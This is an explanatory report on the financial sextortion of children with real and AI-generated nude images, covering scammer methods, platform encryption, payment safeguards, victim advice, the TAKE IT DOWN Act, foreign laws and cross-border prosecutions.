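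An Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation published in November 2026 followed financial sextortion from victims in North America to scammers in Nigeria. It described how scammers quickly move victims from social media to encrypted chat and collect payments through gift cards and money mules. FRONTLINE also reports that many scammers learn the method from friends, and that some join groups run by an experienced scammer who takes a share of the earnings. Closing one account therefore removes only one of the tools such a group probably has.

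The Australian complaints show the same movement between apps. Children under 18 most often named TikTok as the place of first contact, followed by Instagram and Snapchat. They most often named Telegram, iMessage and Snapchat as the place where the threat was made. These rankings may be based on few cases, since most of the regulator's 2,206 sextortion complaints came from adult men.

American reports from 2020 to 2023 mostly named Instagram and Snapchat, but in 2025 TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then "skyrocketed," according to the AP story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, which cites data from Canada's Cybertip.ca. The feature would help a blackmailer in two ways, since a child can send him a nude and he can send the child a fake. It is hard to say how much of the rise the feature caused without the monthly numbers,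 but the timing and the Australian complaints both suggest that it contributed.

TikTok's US company replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, but that advice doesn't help a child who shared none. TikTok also argued that its lack of end-to-end encryption makes the platform less attractive to criminals. This may deter some, but the Canadian data suggest that many used TikTok anyway, perhaps because they needed it only for the first contact.

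### The dispute over encryption

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from matching pictures against hash lists, running classifiers on them or looking for known scripts. NCMEC told the AP that the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% fall in reports in 2024, though it isn't clear how much of the fall encryption caused. Meta had made encryption the default on Facebook Messenger by then, and said it had waited to do so until it had safety features that work in encrypted chats.

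The company can still see an account's age and how many strangers it contacts, and it can read messages that a recipient reports. But it depends much more on the child to report, and children under threat are often too frightened or ashamed to do so.

The same encryption protects everyone else's conversations from the company's staff, from hackers who break into its servers and from governments that demand its records. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, emphasizes that encryption protects journalists, among others. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* describes encryption as closer to infrastructure than to an optional feature for many survivors of domestic violence. Children need privacy too, for instance to tell a friend about abuse at home.

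In March 2026, TikTok said it would not introduce end-to-end encryption for direct messages because encryption would make harmful activity harder to detect. Two weeks later, Meta announced that Instagram would drop its optional end-to-end encryption, according to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*. Since May 8, Instagram has been able to access the text, pictures, videos and voice notes in all direct messages.

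Meta said it removed optional encryption from Instagram messages because very few people used it. Sifaoui (2026) argues in *Built to fail* that low use was to be expected, because users had to turn encryption on themselves and could do so only in some regions. If few people used it, Meta could already read most Instagram messages, so removing it probably does little for child safety by itself. The benefit depends on whether Meta now checks the messages for threats, as the Australian regulator has urged. A blackmailer can still ask the child to move to WhatsApp.

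The dispute is only partly about encryption. Telegram, which the AP story discusses alongside encrypted platforms, offers end-to-end encryption only as an option, so encryption doesn't stop the company from looking for blackmailers' threats in ordinary chats.

Software on the phone is a possible compromise, because it can check a message before the phone encrypts it or after the phone decrypts it. Inman Grant says that effective tools of this kind are already on sale. Much of the disagreement is about who learns the result. If only the child sees a warning, the conversation stays private, but the child may ignore the warning. If the phone automatically alerts the company or the police, they could learn of cases that nobody would have reported. However, a false alarm would then expose an innocent conversation, and a government could later require the same software to search for other content,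 such as political speech.

A private warning about threats would avoid most of these objections. The phone could recognize a common blackmail script, explain that many other children have received the same message, and offer to call a helpline. The warning would work equally well if the image were fake, and a false alarm would only briefly confuse the child. No company seems to have published a test of such a warning for sextortion, but testing one would not require any sexual images, only text.

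### Stopping the payment

Payment companies don't need to see the image or the chat, so encryption and AI don't affect what they can do. Many blackmailers also depend on money mules, who are harder to replace than chat accounts. If several victims have paid into one mule's account, closing it can interrupt several cases at once.

PayPal told the AP that it invests heavily in disrupting suspicious activity and had deleted three mule accounts the AP had identified. Those deletions are little evidence of how well PayPal finds mule accounts on its own. PayPal could publish how many accounts it closed for sextortion and how much money passed through them before it closed them.

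In many countries, banks and payment companies have to report suspicious transactions to a government financial intelligence unit. The unit can also tell them which signs of a particular crime to look for in their records. For sextortion, one likely sign is an account that receives small payments from many unrelated teenagers and quickly passes the money on. A single payment is much harder to recognize, because a typical payment of $100 could also be for concert tickets or a used game console.

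Gift card payments are harder to stop because the child buys a genuine card, which looks like an ordinary sale to the shop, and then sends the blackmailer its code. The card company can freeze the balance if someone reports the code before the blackmailer uses it, so a victim should report it immediately and keep the card and receipt.

A payment app could hold a teenager's first transfer to any new recipient for a few hours. This would sometimes be annoying, but it would give the child time to talk to somebody. The app should also explain the delay and show a helpline number, because a child who finds the payment blocked may otherwise panic or agree to send more pictures instead.

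### What the child can do

Australia's regulator advises victims to stop contact immediately, collect evidence, report the blackmailer to the platform and not pay. NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay, and says that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. NCMEC's advice may suit a panicking child better because it gives the child one manageable step. A child who has already paid should also get help and not send more.

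Paying gives a child little protection, because the blackmailer can keep a copy of a real picture, or make another fake even if he deletes the first. No study seems to have compared children who paid with similar children who refused. But most blackmailers don't carry out the threat, so if a child refuses to pay, the blackmailer probably won't publish the picture.

The most useful evidence is the blackmailer's username and profile, the messages containing the threat, and the details of any payment account or gift card. The child should save these before blocking the account and should not delete the conversation. If the image is fake, the ordinary photograph used to make it is also worth keeping.

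A child doesn't need a parent's permission to ask for help. In the United States, NCMEC answers calls at 1-800-THE-LOST, and anyone in a crisis can call or text 988. British children can contact Childline, and Canadian children can report to Cybertip.ca. Australia has Kids Helpline and Headspace for support, and the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation takes reports from under-18s.

Many children come forward. Among sextortion reports from the public in which NCMEC knew the reporter's relationship to the victim, 94% came from the victim or a parent, and most came from the children themselves. These figures leave out victims who never report, and about one in six victims in Thorn's survey had told nobody. The Canadian teenager who paid $500 spoke to the AP after he turned 18 about events he still hadn't discussed with his family.

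Parents can make it easier for a child to speak up by saying in advance that they won't punish the child for having sent a picture. They should also mention fakes, because a child who has never sent a nude may assume that advice about sextortion doesn't apply to them. If a child reports a threat, the parent's first concern should be how the child is coping. FRONTLINE cites researchers at two American universities who found that sextorted teenagers were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. This may be partly because blackmailers succeed more often with teenagers who were already struggling, but those teenagers need help just as urgently.

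Victims searching for help may also find companies that charge for it. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, sued in October 2026 over what it calls a sextortion relief scheme run under the name Digital Forensics. It alleges that the firm misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the firm's activities at the agency's request, but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Families have reason to be wary of any such promise, since a private company can't force a stranger abroad to delete a picture, and NCMEC and the police help for free.

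## What must platforms remove and report?

In the United States, a platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the depicted person's consent. It must also report CSAM and online enticement to NCMEC once it becomes aware of them. Neither duty requires the platform to search for such content. The removal duty applies only after an image is published, and most blackmailers never carry out their threat to publish.

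### Who has to remove what

Section 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) imposes the removal duty on websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, including messages, videos, images and games. The duty also applies to services that regularly publish or host NCII as part of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly choose their own content and offer chat or comments only as an extra. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act has no exemption for small businesses or end-to-end encrypted platforms.

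A valid request must be in writing and include:

1. the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorized to act for them;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details;
4. contact information.

A parent or guardian can sign the removal request for a minor, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act sets no minimum age, so a 15-year-old who hasn't told their parents can apparently sign too. The signer doesn't have to prove whether the picture is real or fake.

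The platform also has 48 hours to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". Orrick considers it unclear what efforts are reasonable, and the meaning of "identical" is also uncertain. Suppose ten accounts repost a picture and an app recompresses four of the copies. An exact hash would find only six, while a perceptual hash would probably find all ten. On a strict reading, the platform has to remove only the six. The FTC, which enforces the duty, tells platforms in its business guidance that victims don't have to report duplicates. But it only suggests that platforms block new uploads of the same picture and share its hash with NCMEC's Take It Down service, so the child may have to file another request if the blackmailer posts the picture again later.

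The removal duty seems to cover fakes, but this isn't entirely certain. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal part of the Act deals separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. A court could conclude that Congress left fakes out of the removal part on purpose. The case for including them seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction made or altered with technology. The FTC also tells businesses that the duty covers AI-generated images.

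The definition of an intimate image comes from a 2022 law and requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of the fake, sexualized bikini pictures that Grok made.

A platform that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, 1,000 of them could cost a platform about $53 million. That would ruin most nudify services, though the largest social media companies could easily afford it.

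### The clock in a sextortion case

Suppose a blackmailer sends a boy a fake nude of him and demands money. The boy refuses, and on Tuesday morning the blackmailer posts the picture. The boy hears about it from a classmate and files a valid removal request at 1 p.m. The platform has 48 hours, until 1 p.m. on Thursday, to remove the picture. His whole school could see it by then, even if the platform fully complies with the law.

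The boy was probably most frightened on Monday night, before the removal duty applied. The duty may still help a little at that stage, because a helpline can tell a child that platforms must remove a published picture, and a child who believes this may be less likely to pay.

Removal within 48 hours would still be faster than what often happens now. In 2025, images took an average of 2.6 days, or about 62 hours, to come down after a notice from NCMEC. This average doesn't show how many companies would have met a 48-hour limit, since a few very slow websites could raise it a lot. NCMEC's notices also cover a different mix of cases, including decades-old abuse images and pictures on foreign websites that may ignore American law. NCMEC keeps sending notices until the company deals with the image.

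### Pictures in private messages

Sextortionists usually threaten to send the picture directly to the child's friends, and it isn't clear whether the removal duty covers that. The duty applies to images "published" on a platform, but the Act doesn't define "published." The Congressional Research Service says a court could decide that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it. At least one federal court has read publishing to include Twitter's direct messages, but that case concerned a different section of the law, and the appeals court affirmed the decision on other grounds.

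The FTC takes the broader reading in its guidance, which includes messaging services among the covered platforms and messages among the places where intimate images might appear. But the request still has to help the platform find the picture. A child who knows only that "some friends got it" would need a friend to supply the sender's username or report the message. On an encrypted service, the company can't search other people's chats for the picture.

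Fakes shared in groups are even harder to remove. Indicator notes in *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that many circulate in private groups, in disappearing messages that the victim can't see. When classmates pass a fake around, a teacher who persuades them to delete it may achieve more than a removal request.

### Enforcement since May 2026

About a week before the duty took effect, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Discord and X. In the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, he asked them to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request an identifying number. A legal alert, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, notes that some of these instructions go beyond the plain text of the Act. The number is a useful addition because it helps a child show when the 48 hours began.

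On May 19, the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. The website is also called TakeItDown, so a child could easily confuse it with NCMEC's service, which can help before a picture is published.

The next day, the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In the FTC's letter template (2026), staff wrote that they had reason to believe each company was breaking the Act, though they had not formally determined this, and asked for a reply within 48 hours. The suspected violation was failing to give victims a way to request removal, not making the fakes.

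A nudify service could meet that demand by adding a request form and keep making the same images. Removing an image from its servers also doesn't delete the copy a blackmailer has already downloaded. The risk of penalties may still persuade some operators to close or to block American customers. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudify sites, so 12 companies are a small part of the market, even allowing for operators who run several sites.

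As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't seem to have announced a case against any platform for breaking the removal duty. In September it asked the public to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In October it sued a supposed sextortion relief firm, but over false promises to victims, not removal. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a case is only weak evidence that platforms are complying or that the FTC is neglecting the law. The agency could make this easier to judge by publishing how many complaints it has received about each platform.

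### Tests of compliance

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found a way to report a deepfake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five, including the App Store, it found no form for people who weren't logged in, though two of those companies said they would open one on May 19.

Reporting forms can be confusing or hard to find. Snapchat's app had an option for people whose nudes someone had leaked or was threatening to leak, but none specifically for fakes. A boy who never took a nude might not realize that the option was meant for him. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that ads for paid services can push the official forms down in search results.

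Indicator checked only whether forms existed. A study conducted before the duty applied was a better test of what happens after a report. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people to X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringement. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks.

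The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Companies that ignore valid copyright notices can face ruinous lawsuits, and Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. If so, the new duty should speed up removals considerably. The copyright result also shows that X can remove a picture well within 48 hours. But the study covered only one platform, and X may treat reports about children differently.

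Repeating the experiment under the Act would be awkward because a valid request needs a good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent, and a researcher can't truthfully say that about someone who doesn't exist. Platforms could provide the missing evidence, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to cover the Act in their regular transparency reports. The most useful figures would be the number of valid requests, the share that led to removal within 48 hours, and the number that turned out to be false.

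### Wrongful removals

Critics worry that the Act will lead platforms to remove lawful images. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly rejects a request, but the Act protects it if it wrongly removes a picture in good faith. The Act has no specific penalty for people who file false requests, and it gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is especially concerned about false requests targeting trans people, sex workers who post consensual pictures, and political speech. President Trump has said he would use the law for himself too. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with little risk for companies close to the administration, particularly X.

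These concerns matter less when a picture appears to show a naked child. A platform rarely has a good reason to leave such a picture up while it checks the request, and it can restore the picture later if the request was false. Adults, by contrast, post a great deal of consensual nudity and may depend on it for income.

Platforms can also do more than the Act requires. Orrick advises them to explain their decision on each request to both the person who made it and the person who posted the picture. A platform that does this can easily add an appeal. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that companies should publish how they handle requests and use the data to make fewer mistakes.

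Courts may narrow the removal duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing NCII, but those decisions didn't concern a duty to remove it. A platform could argue that the duty restricts lawful speech. It could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims about what their users post, because Congress didn't specify which law prevails if the two conflict.

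Li notes that even when every platform obeys the law, victims still have to search for their own pictures, document them, file each request and start again when a picture appears on another website. A child who has told nobody has to do this alone. Sharing hashes between platforms would remove some of that work, but the Act leaves it voluntary.

### What companies have to report

A removal request gets a picture taken down but doesn't by itself lead to an investigation. The duty to notify NCMEC exists so that the police get the report they need to investigate.

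A company's duty to report sextortion depends on what the blackmailer did. If he persuaded a boy to send a nude, the case involves both enticement and CSAM. If he made a fake from a profile picture and asked only for money, he may not have enticed the child to do anything sexual, but the company would still have to report the fake if it qualified as CSAM. If he only described a picture, the legal duty is less clear, though the company can report him anyway.

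The reports vary widely in quality, partly because federal law lets companies decide much of what to include. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports, or over 2.1 million, didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offense happened. NCMEC gives federal investigators access to these reports, but it can't refer them to the police force responsible for the area. This is a serious problem in financial sextortion cases, where the offender and the child often live on different continents.

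NCMEC named 12 companies that had each sent at least 100 reports and left out this information in more than half of them. Four provide AI services: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. The list also includes Zoom, the dating app Grindr, and Wizz, an app for meeting new people. Amazon's 1.1 million reports about training data could account for about half of all the inadequate reports. Its case is unusual because a picture found in a dataset may not be linked to a user. A company that hosts chats or generates images for account holders has less excuse for omitting this information, since it can usually see at least an account and an IP address.

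NCMEC says that reports from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026, but it hasn't said by how much. NCMEC can now use more of these reports to refer a case to the police or to ask a hosting provider to remove CSAM. Publicly naming the companies may have helped, though some may already have been working on the problem.

Detailed reports matter most when a child is in immediate danger. In 2025, NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports that involved a child in immediate danger or were otherwise urgent. A sextortion report that includes the threat, the time, the account details and the child's likely location could let local police check on the child that evening, which a report containing only an image can't do.

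### Why American law doesn't require searching

A company must report an offense once it learns of it, but the law expressly does not require companies to monitor their users. Many search for CSAM anyway, including those that use NCMEC's hash list. Requiring every platform to search could make it harder to convict the people those searches identify.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches a person's private files. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service by choice. But if the government orders the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude any evidence it found without a warrant.

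In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Pfefferkorn argues that the FTC created this problem when it settled with Aylo (formerly MindGeek), the owner of Pornhub. The FTC and Utah's consumer protection agency had accused Aylo of hosting thousands of items of CSAM and NCII while claiming to prohibit them. Aylo agreed to monitor its sites and pay Utah $5 million, with another $10 million due if it breaks the agreement. A federal judge approved the order on September 8, 2025.

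If Aylo's software now finds CSAM in a user's upload and Aylo reports him, his lawyer can argue that the government ordered the search. Before the settlement, the prosecutor could have answered that Aylo chose to scan its own site. Pfefferkorn concludes that the order will help accused offenders go free.

That conclusion is probably overstated. The defendant would still have to convince a judge that he had a right to privacy in a file he uploaded to a pornography site, and judges sometimes admit evidence that the police obtained in good faith. The order also covers only one company. The argument is much stronger against a law that would require all messaging services to scan private chats, because users have a better claim to privacy there and a large share of prosecutions could be at risk.

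The TAKE IT DOWN Act itself requires platforms to search only for identical copies of an image that a victim has reported. If a platform found a copy in another user's private folder and reported that user to NCMEC, the user could raise the same objection. A platform could avoid most of this risk by searching only public posts, but that would leave private copies in place.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

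The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind other countries, and Britain and Australia go further than the United States in expecting companies to search for known CSAM. The table compares when a platform has to act.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US removal duty | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| US reporting duty | The company learns of the offense | As soon as reasonably possible |
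| UK Online Safety Act | The company becomes aware of the illegal content | Reasonable steps to take it down |
| EU Digital Services Act | A notice from anyone | A timely decision, with no general limit in hours |
| Australian removal notice | An order from the regulator, eSafety | Normally 24 hours |

Britain's Online Safety Act treats both CSAM and NCII as priority offenses. Mai and colleagues explain that services must therefore take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering such images. Ofcom also counts links to the images. Its codes of practice recommend that large platforms and file-sharing services at risk of hosting CSAM compare publicly shared images with hashes of known material. A company may choose another method, but it must be able to show that the method meets its legal duties.

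The EU's Digital Services Act gives people who post pictures more protection than the American law does. Platforms must explain why they removed something, and all but the smallest must offer a free appeal. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Scanning private messages for CSAM raises a separate problem under EU privacy law. A temporary regulation from 2021 allowed companies to scan voluntarily, and lawmakers extended it to April 3, 2026. To scan after that date, companies need a further extension or another legal basis, such as the permanent law the European Commission proposed in 2022.

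In Australia, a victim can complain to eSafety, which can order a service to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. This limit is shorter than the American one, but it begins only when eSafety issues the order, so the victim may wait longer in total. However, eSafety can deal with the platform on the victim's behalf. Separate industry codes and standards require many services to detect known CSAM where technically feasible, but don't require them to weaken end-to-end encryption. Like the hash matching in Ofcom's codes, detecting known material does little against a new fake.

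## Which laws reach the blackmailer, and are they enforced?

Suppose a man in Lagos copies a 15-year-old boy's school photo, makes a fake nude from it, and sends the boy the fake with a demand for $300. The demand is a crime under both American and English law, whether or not the picture is real. Making the picture is almost certainly a crime under English law too, but under US federal law it depends on what the picture shows. These differences rarely matter in practice, because the police never identify most blackmailers.

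### The demand for money

American prosecutors can charge the demand whatever kind of picture it involves. A federal extortion law, 18 U.S.C. § 875(d), makes it a crime to send a message across a state or national border threatening someone's reputation in order to extort money. The maximum sentence is only two years, so prosecutors have good reason to add other charges. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of NCMEC, Coffren (2025) cites a Nigerian man who was sentenced to six years for cyberstalking and other charges after sextorting a young man.

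The TAKE IT DOWN Act added a more specific U.S. federal offense, which covers threats to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable minor in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The forgery must be realistic enough that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. The maximum sentence is 30 months, compared with three years for the same threat about a real picture.

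The offense doesn't seem to require that the picture exist, so it could cover a blackmailer who only describes a convincing fake. It probably doesn't cover a threat to publish an obviously crude fake, even if the child is just as frightened.

The Act may also leave a gap for threats to publish the most explicit fakes. Its publishing offense excludes images that already count as CSAM or as obscene images of child sexual abuse, because laws with heavier penalties cover those. The threat offense covers only threats to commit the publishing offense, so a defendant could argue that the picture he threatened to publish was too explicit for the Act to apply. No court seems to have ruled on this argument. It wouldn't defeat an extortion charge, so a prosecutor would be wise to charge extortion as well.

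The Act's rules on compensating victims and confiscating profits apply only to offenders who publish. If a victim pays and the blackmailer never posts the picture, the victim would need another law to get the money back.

The maximum sentence for the demand is much higher in England and Wales, where blackmail (making an unwarranted demand with menaces) carries up to 14 years in prison. Threatening to share an intimate image is a separate offense there, and Mai and colleagues note that its wording doesn't distinguish between real and synthetic images.

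### When a fake nude counts as CSAM

Federal CSAM law covers pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to engage in "sexually explicit conduct". A fake that keeps a boy's face makes him identifiable. But the law defines that conduct as intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. If the fake only shows him standing naked in the pose from his school photo, whether the law covers it depends on what "lascivious" means.

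Many courts interpret the term using a list of factors from a 1986 case, such as whether the picture focuses on the genitals and whether its maker meant it to arouse the viewer. In 2022, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the term more narrowly, holding that nudity counts only if the way the child is shown suggests intercourse or one of the other three acts in the definition, according to *United States v. Charles Hillie*.

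A plain standing nude is probably not CSAM under the narrow reading. It might not be under the broader one either, since the blackmailer could argue that he wanted money and didn't care whether the picture aroused anyone. A fake that shows a sexual act would be CSAM under either reading.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act fills part of this gap. As *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) points out, the Act covers any image of a minor that shows uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a female nipple, even if the exhibition isn't lascivious. But it punishes only publishing such an image or threatening to. Someone who makes a non-lascivious nude image of a 15-year-old and keeps it may not have broken any federal law, though some states also punish creating such images.

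To convict someone of publishing a fake of a minor, a prosecutor also has to prove that the person intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse somebody. A blackmailer who posts the picture because a boy refused to pay would find it hard to deny that he meant to humiliate the boy. He might have a better defense if he sent it privately to two of the boy's friends, because the Act doesn't define "publish".

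English law has a much smaller gap, if any. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "indecent" photographs and pseudo-photographs of children. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. According to Mai and colleagues, "indecent" covers erotic poses as well as sexual imagery. A realistic nude of a 15-year-old made for blackmail would very probably qualify, and making, possessing or distributing it would then be a crime. A separate law from 2009 covers some images that don't look like photographs, such as cartoons.

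In 2025, Parliament also made it an offense to create a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. This adds little protection for children, since making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child was already illegal.

### Real children and invented children

American law also treats a fake of a real child differently from a picture of a child who doesn't exist. In 1996, Congress banned computer images that merely appeared to show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court had earlier allowed governments to ban CSAM, even when it wasn't obscene, to protect the children abused in making it, but the justices reasoned that a wholly computer-generated picture has no such victim.

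The Court did not rule on a separate provision, which nobody had challenged, covering innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. It did note that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children", and several lower courts have since upheld convictions for them. This provision would apply to the school photo, so the 2002 decision does little to help the blackmailer.

Congress responded to that decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene images of minors engaging in sexually explicit conduct even if the minor doesn't exist. A picture is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test from 1973:

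1. The average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
2. It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The PROTECT Act doesn't cover a picture that shows only nudity, because the picture still has to show sexually explicit conduct. A separate offense, sending obscene material to a child under 16, could apply if the blackmailer sends the 15-year-old a sufficiently explicit fake.

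The latest major ruling, issued by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit on August 25, limits the PROTECT Act further (law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Anderegg allegedly used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of obscene images of invented children and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. The court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images, but he still faces charges of producing them, distributing them, and sending them to a child under 16.

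The court had to follow two older decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for CSAM showing real children. The government conceded that Anderegg's images didn't show any real child, so the court applied *Stanley*.

The government argued that offenders could use generated images to groom children, that such images normalize abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that they make it harder to prove that a child in another picture is real. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had considered and rejected all four arguments in 2002.

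The last argument has become much stronger since then. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in banning some generated images if technology ever made it impossible to prove that other images were real. Two of the three judges in the Anderegg case wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would be useful, given how realistic generated images have become.

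The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also doesn't protect anyone who sends such images. Investigators found Anderegg because he sent them on Instagram and Meta reported his message to the CyberTipline. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026) describes a Utah man who was sentenced three weeks after the ruling, after police found digitally altered CSAM on his phone. The two outcomes differ, but they are consistent if his pictures showed real children.

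The table applies these laws to the fake made from the school photo.

| What the blackmailer does | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the fake | A crime if it shows sexually explicit conduct; a plain nude may not qualify | Making an indecent pseudo-photograph |
| Keeps it | The same distinction | Possessing an indecent pseudo-photograph |
| Demands money and threatens to publish it | Extortion; threatening to publish a digital forgery | Blackmail; threatening to share an intimate image |
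| Sends it to the boy | Distributing CSAM if it is sexually explicit; sending obscene material to a child under 16 | Distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph |
| Publishes it | Distributing CSAM if it is sexually explicit; otherwise publishing a digital forgery, with up to three years in prison | Distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph; sharing an intimate image |

A blackmailer faces a much longer possible sentence if he uses the fake to get real pictures, because coercing a minor into sexually explicit conduct to produce an image carries at least 15 years in prison under federal law. A blackmailer who makes his own fake and asks only for money avoids that charge, even though the child may be just as frightened.

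### Arrests and prison sentences

The first person sentenced under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, James Strahler, received 15 years in September 2026. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act allows at most three years for one offense, so much of the sentence probably came from other charges or many counts. Federal prosecutors in New York had also announced two arrests under the Act by June, according to Orrick.

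These cases show that prosecutors are willing to use the Act against people they can arrest in the United States. Financial sextortionists are often in West Africa, where an American prosecutor needs another government's help.

That help has led to some long prison sentences. *Côte d'Ivoire : trois personnes condamnées à 20 ans de prison* reports that three Ivorians received 20 years and six received 10 for financial sextortion and money laundering whose victims included American minors. Police arrested eight more people, who are awaiting trial.

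On December 4, the US Justice Department linked 13 men in Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria to sextortion cases in which American children died, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026). A Vanguard story from December 8, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), reports that the wider crackdown has led to the arrest or prosecution of dozens of men. Their schemes targeted thousands of people in the United States, Canada and four European countries.

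Nigeria has also extradited suspects. Two men arrived in the US to face charges in Mississippi and North Carolina after arrests in a wider operation with the FBI, according to a September Daily Trust story (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). But extradition can take years. *Nigerian extradited to US for fatal sextortion of minor* (John, 2026) reports that police in Nigeria arrested one suspect in 2023, three years before the extradition. A witness who was 15 at the time of such an arrest would be 18 before the case reached an American court.

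Trying suspects in their own country avoids this delay, provided the local police have the evidence and the courts take the crime seriously. The sentences in Côte d'Ivoire suggest that some courts do.

Governments have also worked with companies to close accounts. *Department of Justice Announces Results of Law Enforcement and Private Industry Joint* (2026) describes a week of joint action in October against online scam accounts and criminal networks in West Africa. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said her office had partnered with Britain's National Crime Agency and prosecutors in England and Wales. The operation targeted online scams in general, so its results don't measure action against sextortion.

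Nobody seems to publish the share of sextortion reports that lead to an arrest, but it must be small. Even 100 arrests would be only one for every 500 financial sextortion reports that NCMEC received in 2025. This ratio somewhat understates enforcement, because one blackmailer can be responsible for many reports. But it also compares several years of arrests with one year of reports, so the typical blackmailer still has little reason to expect arrest.

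It also isn't clear how many of the arrested men used generated images. According to Coffren, NCMEC received 75 reports from the public of financial sextortion involving AI in the first half of 2025. It received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in total over the same period. The 75 reports can't show how common fakes are, because they leave out reports from companies and cases in which the person reporting didn't mention AI. But they suggest that investigators have few cases clearly identified as involving a fake.

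### Why investigations are slow

To find a blackmailer in Lagos, an investigator might first ask Instagram for the account's email address and login records. These could lead to a Nigerian phone company, which would have to identify who was using the connection. Tracing the payment might lead only to a money mule in a third country. Even if the investigator finds the right phone, prosecutors must still prove who used it to send the threat. Each step may require a formal request to a different company or government, and some records may be gone before the request arrives.

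Investigating these cases is harder when the blackmailer moves to encrypted chat. Coffren told the Associated Press that it is "very difficult to be able to piece together these cases", according to the story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The messaging company may not be able to supply the threatening messages, so the copy on the child's phone may be the only one investigators can get.

Blackmailers abroad can be traced. FRONTLINE and the Associated Press found the person who had blackmailed a Canadian teenager, although they lacked the police's power to demand records. The FBI has a law enforcement attaché in Abuja who can work directly with Nigerian investigators. Investigators could probably solve many more cases with enough time, but they have far too many reports to give each one that much attention.

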